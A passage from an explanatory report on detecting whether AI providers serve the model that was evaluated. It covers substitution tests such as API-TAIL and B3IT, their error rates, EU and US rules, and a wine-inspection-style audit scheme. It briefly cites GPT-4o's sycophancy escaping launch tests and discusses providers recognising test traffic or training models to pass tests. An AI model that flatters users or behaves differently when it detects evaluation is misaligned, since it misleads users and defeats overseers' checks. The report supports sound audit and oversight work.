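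This test detected 4-bit versions of three small models fairly well. It flagged 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral about 5% of the time on average, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a trivial difference can cause a test to flag an endpoint. In their trials, the position-by-position test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint every time. The service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which misaligned the text with the reference. After the team restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

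### Quantised and partly substituted models

In April 2025, Cai and colleagues tried several methods for detecting providers who quantise a model or replace it for only some requests. One method used text classifiers, which could not recognise 8-bit models.

Asking the model what it was did not help either. In 500 attempts per model, the models usually named their family and developer, but correctly gave their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt that gave a false name usually changed the answer.

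Benchmarks were almost as uninformative. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On graduate-level science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. Like a tasting panel in Côtes de Bourg, a benchmark tests whether the product is acceptable, so a good substitute would usually pass.

Even with random sampling turned off, hosting services' answers across 100 questions never fully matched those that Cai and colleagues generated locally, probably because of differences in chips and software.

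Gao and colleagues' test had power below 20% on smaller models, even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. Its median power of 77.4% also covered larger models and other kinds of change. On larger models, power fell to about 5% when a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version.

The formula for distance explains much of this loss. If a provider takes a share ρ of its answers from another model R, then

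distance(P, Q) = ρ² × distance(P, R).

At 20% substitution, only 4% of the original distance remains, and at 10% only 1%. Averaging over all the answers therefore makes partial substitution much harder to detect as the substituted share falls. Looking for individual answers that don't belong would work better.

Cai and colleagues found that log-probabilities were the strongest evidence of which model is being served, short of using special hardware. Checking them requires a reference copy of the model and a provider willing to return them. They concluded that no software method could reliably catch a provider determined to hide a substitution. Later work has improved detection of partial substitution, at least for models with public weights.

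### Why honest providers differ

A host can serve exactly the advertised weights and still produce a different distribution of outputs. It may use a different temperature, exclude very unlikely words, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt. Few hosts document all of these choices, so an auditor who compares every host with one reference set-up will flag some honest ones.

To avoid flagging honest providers, a test can use a composite null hypothesis, which treats a provider as honest if any setting on a list of legitimate ones could explain its answers. Gao and colleagues used a list of two settings, 32-bit and 16-bit weights, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. A longer list protects more honest providers but also makes it easier for substituted models to pass.

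The list also defines what counts as the same product, which the formal definition of a stable name left open. If the list includes 4-bit weights, the auditor has already accepted a 4-bit copy as a version of the model. That may suit someone checking whether a different model is being served under the same name, but not a buyer who paid for full precision.

### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with a composite null hypothesis. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, but needs only text from the provider.

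The auditor runs the advertised model over each returned answer and records how surprising it finds each token. A token to which the model gives probability q has a surprisal of −ln q, so unlikely tokens have high values. For the token at position t, let sₜ be its surprisal, Hₜ the average surprisal the model would expect there, and σₜ² the variance. The score for the whole answer is

z = S / √V, where S = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) and V = Σσₜ².

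Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and at each position the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. Their surprisals are 0.105 and 2.303, so the expected surprisal at each position is 0.325 and the variance is 0.434. An answer that uses the less likely token three times, as the model would on average, has a z-score of 0, and one that uses it eight times has a z-score of 3.04. Answers written by another model often contain tokens that the advertised model would rarely produce, which raises the score.

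The score also depends on temperature. If the provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumes, every answer contains more unlikely words and looks suspicious. The auditor therefore tries 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80, and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero:

T̂ = the T that minimises |Σ zᵣ(T)|, summed over all answers r.

A single temperature is fitted to the whole batch, so it can compensate for a shift that affects every answer but not for a few odd answers. In one trial, replacing 10% of the answers raised the average fitted temperature only from 0.498 to 0.567.

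At the fitted temperature, the auditor counts the answers with z above 3. To learn how many to expect from an honest provider, the auditor generates answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate settings, including different temperatures, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and lower-precision weights. For each setting, Mei and colleagues simulated 2,000 honest audits and found the count that 95% of them did not exceed. They used the largest of these counts as the threshold.

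Under a normal distribution, a score above 3 occurs about once in 740 answers, or an average of 0.27 times in a batch of 200. The thresholds for 200 answers ranged from 5 to 8, so nearly all of this allowance is for honest variation that changing the temperature cannot reproduce. The allowance also makes substitution harder to detect. If a provider replaces 10% of the answers, about 20 of the 200, with another model's, a threshold of 7 means that at least eight answers must score above 3 before the test flags the provider.

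### Results on real endpoints

Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B. The main study used 143,955 responses, including those from substitute models. Some requests asked for at most 30 tokens at a fixed temperature. Others imitated ordinary use, with the provider's default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens.

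The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, above the threshold's 5% target but below the team's 10% limit. The rate was under 1% for 23 of the 26 endpoints with both kinds of request. If the list of legitimate settings had left out repetition penalties, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of audits with short answers.

The team measured the test's statistical power by mixing answers from other models into genuine answers generated locally. The table shows the chance of detection when 10% of 200 answers came from a substitute model.

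| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Ordinary user settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
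| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings, a large improvement over the older tests, which performed badly under partial substitution. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

The test never detected the previous Qwen release when the answers came from the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings. Doubling the number of requests made no difference, and even at 25% substitution the test caught only 7% of cases. It detected the same release from another host 69% of the time. The result therefore depends on the settings as well as the model, and two deployments of the same substitute can give opposite results. Mei and colleagues don't explain the failure, but the platform's defaults may produce few of the unlikely words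 that the test counts.

The paper comes from a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, which also adapted the rival methods for the comparison. In the short-answer trials where the team ran them, the adapted versions of both older tests had no power to detect 10% substitution by the main substitutes. This is partly because both had to use the same long list of legitimate settings, which neither was designed for. The position-by-position test also had only two answers per prompt in the main comparison, instead of about ten, but it still had no power in a separate check on Qwen with ten. The team fixed the thresholds and comparisons before scoring any answers, which makes selective reporting less likely. Even so, independent researchers should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the ranking.

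The selection of endpoints also makes the false-alarm rate look lower than it is. The team excluded ten endpoints that used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. Under ordinary user settings, the test flagged five of the six Gemma endpoints in this group more than 10% of the time. It flagged a Qwen endpoint with a documented system prompt in 99% of audits. The team also could not inspect any provider's servers, so it relied on provider information and a short probe to judge whether each endpoint was honest.

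### What an alarm means

Suppose an auditor tests 100 endpoints, and five of them use another model for 10% of their answers. If the test catches 69% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest endpoints, the auditor would expect about 3.5 correct alarms and 4.8 false ones, so most of the flagged providers would be honest. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which is closer to the rate for most of the 26 endpoints, the auditor would expect only about 0.5 false alarms.

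Repeating the audit removes false alarms due to bad luck but not those due to unusual settings, because an honest provider with such settings tends to fail again. Calibration can also go wrong for a single pair of models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test of model substitution on endpoints from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. The false-alarm rate was 2% overall but 39% for one pair. The honest sample used to calibrate that pair contained no suspicious answers, but 6.2% of the honest answers in the audit were suspicious.

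A correct alarm shows a difference but not its cause. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) found that overriding a model's configuration could trigger an alarm even though the model had not changed. The documentation of *servseal*, a small open-source testing tool, warns that a compressed relative of a model can look much like an aggressively quantised copy. An alarm is a good reason to ask the provider for an explanation, or for stronger evidence such as an attestation report, but it is not enough to support an accusation of fraud.

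The difference may not matter to the user, either. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) reports little association between its measures of how far a hosted model has drifted and the model's accuracy on hard science questions. But endpoints with extreme deviations did worse on long command-line tasks. Gao and colleagues had found a moderate correlation between distance and differences in programming scores.

A pass proves less than an alarm, because it shows only that the test, with whatever statistical power it had, found no difference on the questions asked. Ristea and Mavroudis describe this kind of evidence as probabilistic, meaning that asking more questions increases confidence but never proves that the served model is identical to the tested one.

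Anyone relying on a pass also has to assume that the provider did not recognise the test traffic and handle it differently. Both Mei and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues test with ordinary user questions, which are harder to recognise than a fixed set of prompts. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try their test against a provider who knew how it worked.

### Closed models and their resellers

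API-TAIL and the rank-based test both need the advertised model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT. When another company resells access to a closed model, an auditor can use a trusted endpoint as the reference instead. Miao's method compares the text from the two endpoints question by question and combines the results into one statistical test. The signal in *AgentProv* (2026) is which tool a model chooses when several would do the job.

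Such a comparison can show that a reseller's service differs from the reference. If the reference is the developer's own service, the comparison can't show whether the developer still serves the model that evaluators tested. Outsiders need answers from an earlier date to check that.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes over time by sending the letter "x", asking for one token in reply and recording the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary between identical requests, so the test compares their averages over two periods. Testing one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices.

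The team followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four were in models with public weights, which users might have expected to be more stable. The other three included one in xAI's Grok 4 and one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly.

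Log-probability tracking detected no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Yet the system_fingerprint codes that Ristea and Mavroudis later collected for that snapshot varied widely. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that many fingerprint changes come with little change in the model's output. The main drawback of log-probability tracking is limited access to log-probabilities, which only 23% of the responding endpoints on OpenRouter returned.

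### Detecting change from text alone

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) introduced B3IT, a method that doesn't need log-probabilities. It looks for prompts at which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, only rounding differences are random, and they decide between the tied tokens, so the answer varies. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time.

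The auditor finds these "border inputs" by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those whose replies differ. The auditor then samples each chosen prompt 50 times to record how the model normally responds. A later check needs only three samples from each of five prompts.

A single prompt would be unreliable. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all be the same with probability

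2 × (1/2)³ = 25%,

even though nothing has changed. The chance that this happens for all five prompts at once is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Chauvin and colleagues use a more flexible measure, the average shift across the five prompts, but it benefits from the extra prompts in the same way.

In laboratory tests on nine open models, B3IT ranked a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best earlier text-only method did so 61% of the time at the same cost, $2.20 a year for hourly checks. B3IT could often detect a single step of further training.

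The team then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these was a change that the host Together AI had announced in its public changelog. On 29 January, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A developer who kept using the old name without reading the changelog would have received the new model's answers.

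B3IT doesn't require access to a model's weights, so in principle it suits closed models. But the models tested in the laboratory had at most 9 billion parameters, and a survey of 131 inexpensive endpoints found border inputs on only 78% of them. The method also requires access to the first token a model produces. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, and would have the same difficulty with any other service that hides it.

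Neither tracking method can tell retrained weights from new chips or software. For closed models this is often the most important question, because behaviour can change even when the model's name is supposed to refer to a fixed version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports such a change in a Claude snapshot whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to update. One component of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have missed the change. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior" and suggests that the model's policy on when to reason had changed, not its ability.

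Tracking also detects only changes made after it starts. If an outsider begins a month after release, a steady record shows that the service has been stable since then, but not that it matches the model in the safety report. An evaluator with early access could make that comparison possible by saving answers during the evaluation, but would have to collect them from the servers that customers will use. Chauvin and colleagues found that the border inputs of different hosts serving the same model were strongly correlated but did not overlap completely, so moving to different machines could set off the test even if the weights had not changed.

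## Rules and inspections after a model is released

Outsiders who find that a served model has changed can ask the provider for an explanation, but they can't insist on one. A regulator can, if the law entitles it to the evidence. EU and California rules require new assessments and reports when a provider changes an evaluated model, but neither set of rules requires the provider to prove that the model it serves is the one that was tested.

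### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act is strictest about high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must first carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the stand-alone uses the Act lists, including employment and education. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to certify them.

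A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system as an example. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

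A provider can therefore influence which later changes count as substantial modifications by writing a broad first assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper prepared with support or input from Apple, Microsoft and other companies, gives the example of a recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model. The vendor replaces that model with a newer version, and the change significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether the change is a substantial modification depends on whether the vendor's first assessment covered it in advance.

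CERRE also describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarm thresholds after surgery. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance. The second system now receives scores unlike those it was validated on, so its warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Probably neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

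Of the Act's rules, those for notified bodies come closest to tying a product to a test. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the certificate must contain the data needed to identify the system. The provider has to tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether to repeat the assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. The body also audits the provider periodically and may run more tests. But the annex doesn't require the identifying data to include a hash, or the tests to use the version customers receive. The body can demand the trained model only after all other reasonable means have failed.

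These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it has been in force since 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The Commission's online copy of Article 43 does not yet include the amendments, so some details may differ. The compliance company Modulos says that systems already on the market by those dates stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, which gives their providers a reason to describe changes as minor.

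### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and recall them began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers can show that they comply by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other means. The Code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk".

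A provider that signs the Code must send a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it releases a model, though in some cases it may send the report slightly later. The report describes the versions on offer, includes the system prompt and justifies the provider's view that the risks are acceptable. The provider must update the report if something materially undermines that justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing per answer. If the provider made the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before users get the new version.

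For its most capable models, a provider must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. Every update includes a changelog with a version number and a date.

These duties are stronger than those a French grower had after receiving a certificate under the agrément. But the provider judges first whether a change is material, and OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle. The Code also uses "model" for a group of versions with different tools or safeguards. The AI Office may know which versions exist, but users can't tell from the report which one answered them.

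No measure in the chapter requires proof that the version being served is the one described in the report. The Code does mention attested hardware, but as a way to protect unreleased weights from theft. A provider that installed it for that could also use it to show customers which weights it serves.

The AI Office could do its own rough check of whether a released model matches the tested one, by sending inputs from the Model Report to the public service and comparing the outputs. Model Reports include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation to help the office interpret the results, and it can ask for more. Five samples would reveal little about a model whose answers are partly random, but several hundred might reveal more.

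CERRE notes that providers often test an updated model against the current one by giving it to randomly selected users. The Act exempts testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions", and it is unclear when a trial of a general-purpose model counts as a release. If such trials are exempt, some users could be using a version that no Model Report covers.

### California and the US government

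California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main rule on changes, quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an earlier one. ZwillGen says the report includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that developers may publish the report at the same time as the model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

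Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework too. It has to cover topics including the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased weights from unauthorised changes (Mayer Brown, 2025). That protection could stop an intruder from altering a model, but it would not reveal a change the developer had approved. A developer can meet all these duties without giving anyone a hash, a reference copy or other evidence of what it serves.

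A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company has to show that the model it released is the one officials tested, and 30 days is enough time to train a model further.

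Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before Congress, none of which was law as of 4 December. All three would set up evaluations and let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, much like the agrément, and would likewise not ensure that the released model matches the tested one unless it also required checks after release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could more easily notice later changes to a model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it seems the least likely of the three to require proof of a match.

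### Four devices from wine inspection

Ristea and Mavroudis point out that laws such as the AI Act treat an audit as informative until the provider declares a change. If regulators can't detect undeclared changes, they have to either repeat audits on a fixed schedule or treat every use as possibly involving an uncertified system, and both are costly.

French wine inspectors rely on occasional checks, supported by declarations, retained bottles and grades. The table adapts four of their methods to AI. The scheme is inferred from the comparison with wine, although the Code and other sources already contain parts of it.

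| Device | Who holds what | What inspectors compare | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared releases | The inspection body holds a dated list of changes | The list and the provider's deployment logs | Serving an undeclared configuration |
| Sealed reference copy | The provider holds the copy, and the inspection body holds its hash | The copy's current hash and the original one | A missing or altered copy |
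| Unannounced samples | Inspectors hold answers from ordinary accounts | Those answers and new ones from the reference copy | A confirmed difference that no declaration explains |
| More checks after a failure | The inspection body holds each provider's record | Confirmed breaches over time | Obstructing the extra checks |

### Declaring each release

An AI provider could send inspectors a declaration before it moves users to a new configuration, much as a Bordeaux estate declares a bottling. The declaration would list the date, the parts that changed, the share of users affected and the root hash of the new manifest. The Code's changelog has some of this information, but it covers updates to the Model Report, so a provider need not record a change it considers immaterial.

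AI services change far more often than an estate bottles wine. A provider that updates its service every day would make 365 declarations a year, but its deployment software could send them automatically. Côtes de Bourg already offers lighter reporting to businesses that bottle continuously.

Urgent fixes, such as OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, need an exception. The provider could make the fix first and declare it within a day.

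Inspectors would check the list by looking for deployment log entries that have no matching declaration. A dishonest provider could falsify both the logs and the declarations, so this measure needs to be combined with the other three.

### Keeping a sealed reference copy

A wine producer could refill the sample bottles it keeps, but an AI provider can safely keep its own reference copy, because the inspection body needs only the copy's hash to detect any alteration. The copy should include the serving software, system prompt and filters, because the weights alone can't reproduce the service.

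Each extra copy of the weights also gives thieves another target. The European Commission's Code requires providers to protect unreleased weights with encryption, a register of every device that stores them, and alerts if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. The reference copy would need at least the same protection. It could stay in the provider's secure storage and run only on an attested machine, so inspectors would see its answers but not the weights.

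The alternative is escrow, in which an independent custodian keeps the encrypted copy. If the provider and the regulator each held half of the key, none of the three could open it alone. Escrow prevents a provider from deleting an embarrassing version, but storing the weights at another site adds a security risk. That risk is probably worth taking only for a provider that has already lost or altered a copy. For other providers, treating a lost copy as a breach should be enough of a deterrent.

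Old versions of a model are cheap to store. A model the size of Llama 4 Maverick takes up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so ten versions would fit in 8 terabytes. Running an old version is harder once its chips and software are out of use. The Code requires providers to keep documentation for at least ten years after release, but this doesn't include the weights. Providers could keep a reference copy of the weights for a shorter time, perhaps until a year after they stop serving that version.

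Some disputes can be settled without the weights. In Bicakci's design for grant evaluation, attested hardware signs a dated record that contains hashes of the proposal, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the result. An appeals board can check the record without seeing the model. Safety evaluators could keep similar records of their tests, and a thief would gain little from stealing those records. But records can't be used to answer new questions, so they can't fully replace a reference copy.

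### Drawing unannounced samples

Under the Code, providers must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The main exception is for models that are no riskier than one already assessed. Providers may not train on these test runs without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules. This access helps evaluators find dangers, but the provider supplies it and may know who is using it, so it is closer to tasting bottles the producer has handed over than to tasting bottles taken from stock.

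To get what users get, inspectors would need ordinary accounts. Ristea and Mavroudis advise testers to blend in with normal traffic by varying their accounts, locations, network addresses and patterns of use. An inspection could then work as follows:

1. Inspectors collect answers through these accounts over several weeks.
2. They then give the questions to the provider, which runs the reference copy on them in an attested machine.
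3. They compare the two sets of answers with a statistical test that both sides accepted beforehand.
4. If the answers differ, the provider must identify a declared change that explains the difference, or supply records that let inspectors recompute the original answers.

The order matters because the provider learns the questions only after it has served the answers. The provider must also record the settings used for each answer. Otherwise, ordinary differences in sampling could be mistaken for substitution.

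An alarm from the third step should not count as a breach. If inspectors tested an honest provider every week with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

Even at 0.5%, it would be about 23%. These figures assume independent tests. The breach should therefore be the provider's failure to explain the difference in the fourth step.

### Inspecting more often after a failure

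The Code already requires providers to broaden or deepen their own risk assessments in response to light tests, monitoring and reports of serious incidents. An outside inspection body could vary its checks in the same way. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so the body could inspect all of them and use their records to decide how often to inspect each one.

For example, inspectors might sample a provider with a clean record once a quarter, unannounced. After a confirmed breach, they would sample every month and check every major release. After a second, they would check each major release before users received it, as Quali-Bordeaux does with wine from grade C operators. These frequencies are illustrative, and a real scheme would need to set them from experience.

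The grade should depend on undeclared differences, not on how many changes a provider makes. Otherwise providers would have a reason to leave faults in place. An accident that the provider finds and reports promptly should also count less against the provider than one that inspectors discover. Without that distinction, a company in Anthropic's position in 2025 might have preferred not to publish its account of the serving faults.

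AI providers should not recover a good grade too easily. In Côtes de Bourg, an operator can move from grade B back to grade A with one acceptable lot. An AI provider could pass one sampling round only because it had changed nothing that month. Requiring it to pass several rounds, including at least one after a major release, would be safer.

The AI Act lets a provider choose its notified body, so a provider with a poor grade might move to a more lenient one. Annex VII requires a written declaration that the provider has not made the same application to another body. A grading scheme would also need the provider's record to follow it to the new body.

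### Deciding which changes need a new evaluation

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. DeepSeek made ten documented releases under one name in nineteen months. Evaluating them one after another, at 20 days each, would have taken about 200 of the roughly 410 working days in that period. If prompts and filters changed daily, it would be impossible to fully evaluate every version.

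The Commission's guide to EU product rules, which CERRE cites, says that a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. CERRE suggests publishing examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software does. CERRE sorts possible changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation's oversight.

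Using these categories, a regulator could set a default response to each kind of change. This version is an inference from the sources and goes further than CERRE's proposal:

- New drivers or chips from an approved list would need only a log entry.
- A changed prompt, filter or numerical precision would need a declaration and a short regression test, which repeats a fixed set of questions to find unwanted changes.
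- New weights, new tools or a large increase in reasoning effort would need a fresh risk assessment, with new tests wherever the old results might no longer hold.

A failed regression test would move a change into the last group. Sorting changes by type relies less on the provider to predict their effects. The GPT-4o update involved new weights, so it would have needed a fresh assessment no matter how subtle OpenAI expected it to be.

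The threshold for failing the test also needs a fixed baseline. If the rule ignores any update that lowers a model's refusal rate by less than two percentage points from the previous version, ten updates of 1.5 points each would lower it by 15 points without triggering an evaluation. If inspectors compared each version with the last fully evaluated one, the second update would trigger an evaluation.

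A short test can find only fairly large changes. Suppose the evaluated model refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a test, and inspectors accept a 5% false-alarm rate. They would need about 340 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 90%, and about 6,400 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 94%. These figures assume separate random requests for each version. Using the same requests for both would usually reduce the number needed.

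The European Commission's Code already allows a shortcut of this kind. A provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed if the new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of relevant capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must also have found no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. This comparison works best for dangerous skills. A model can become less willing to refuse requests without becoming more capable, and the provider may not know about the change until users complain.

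Adding many more questions of the same kind to a test can still miss a new kind of problem, as OpenAI's launch tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. New questions should be added to regression tests after each incident, and inspectors should keep some of them secret so that providers can't train a model to pass the tests.
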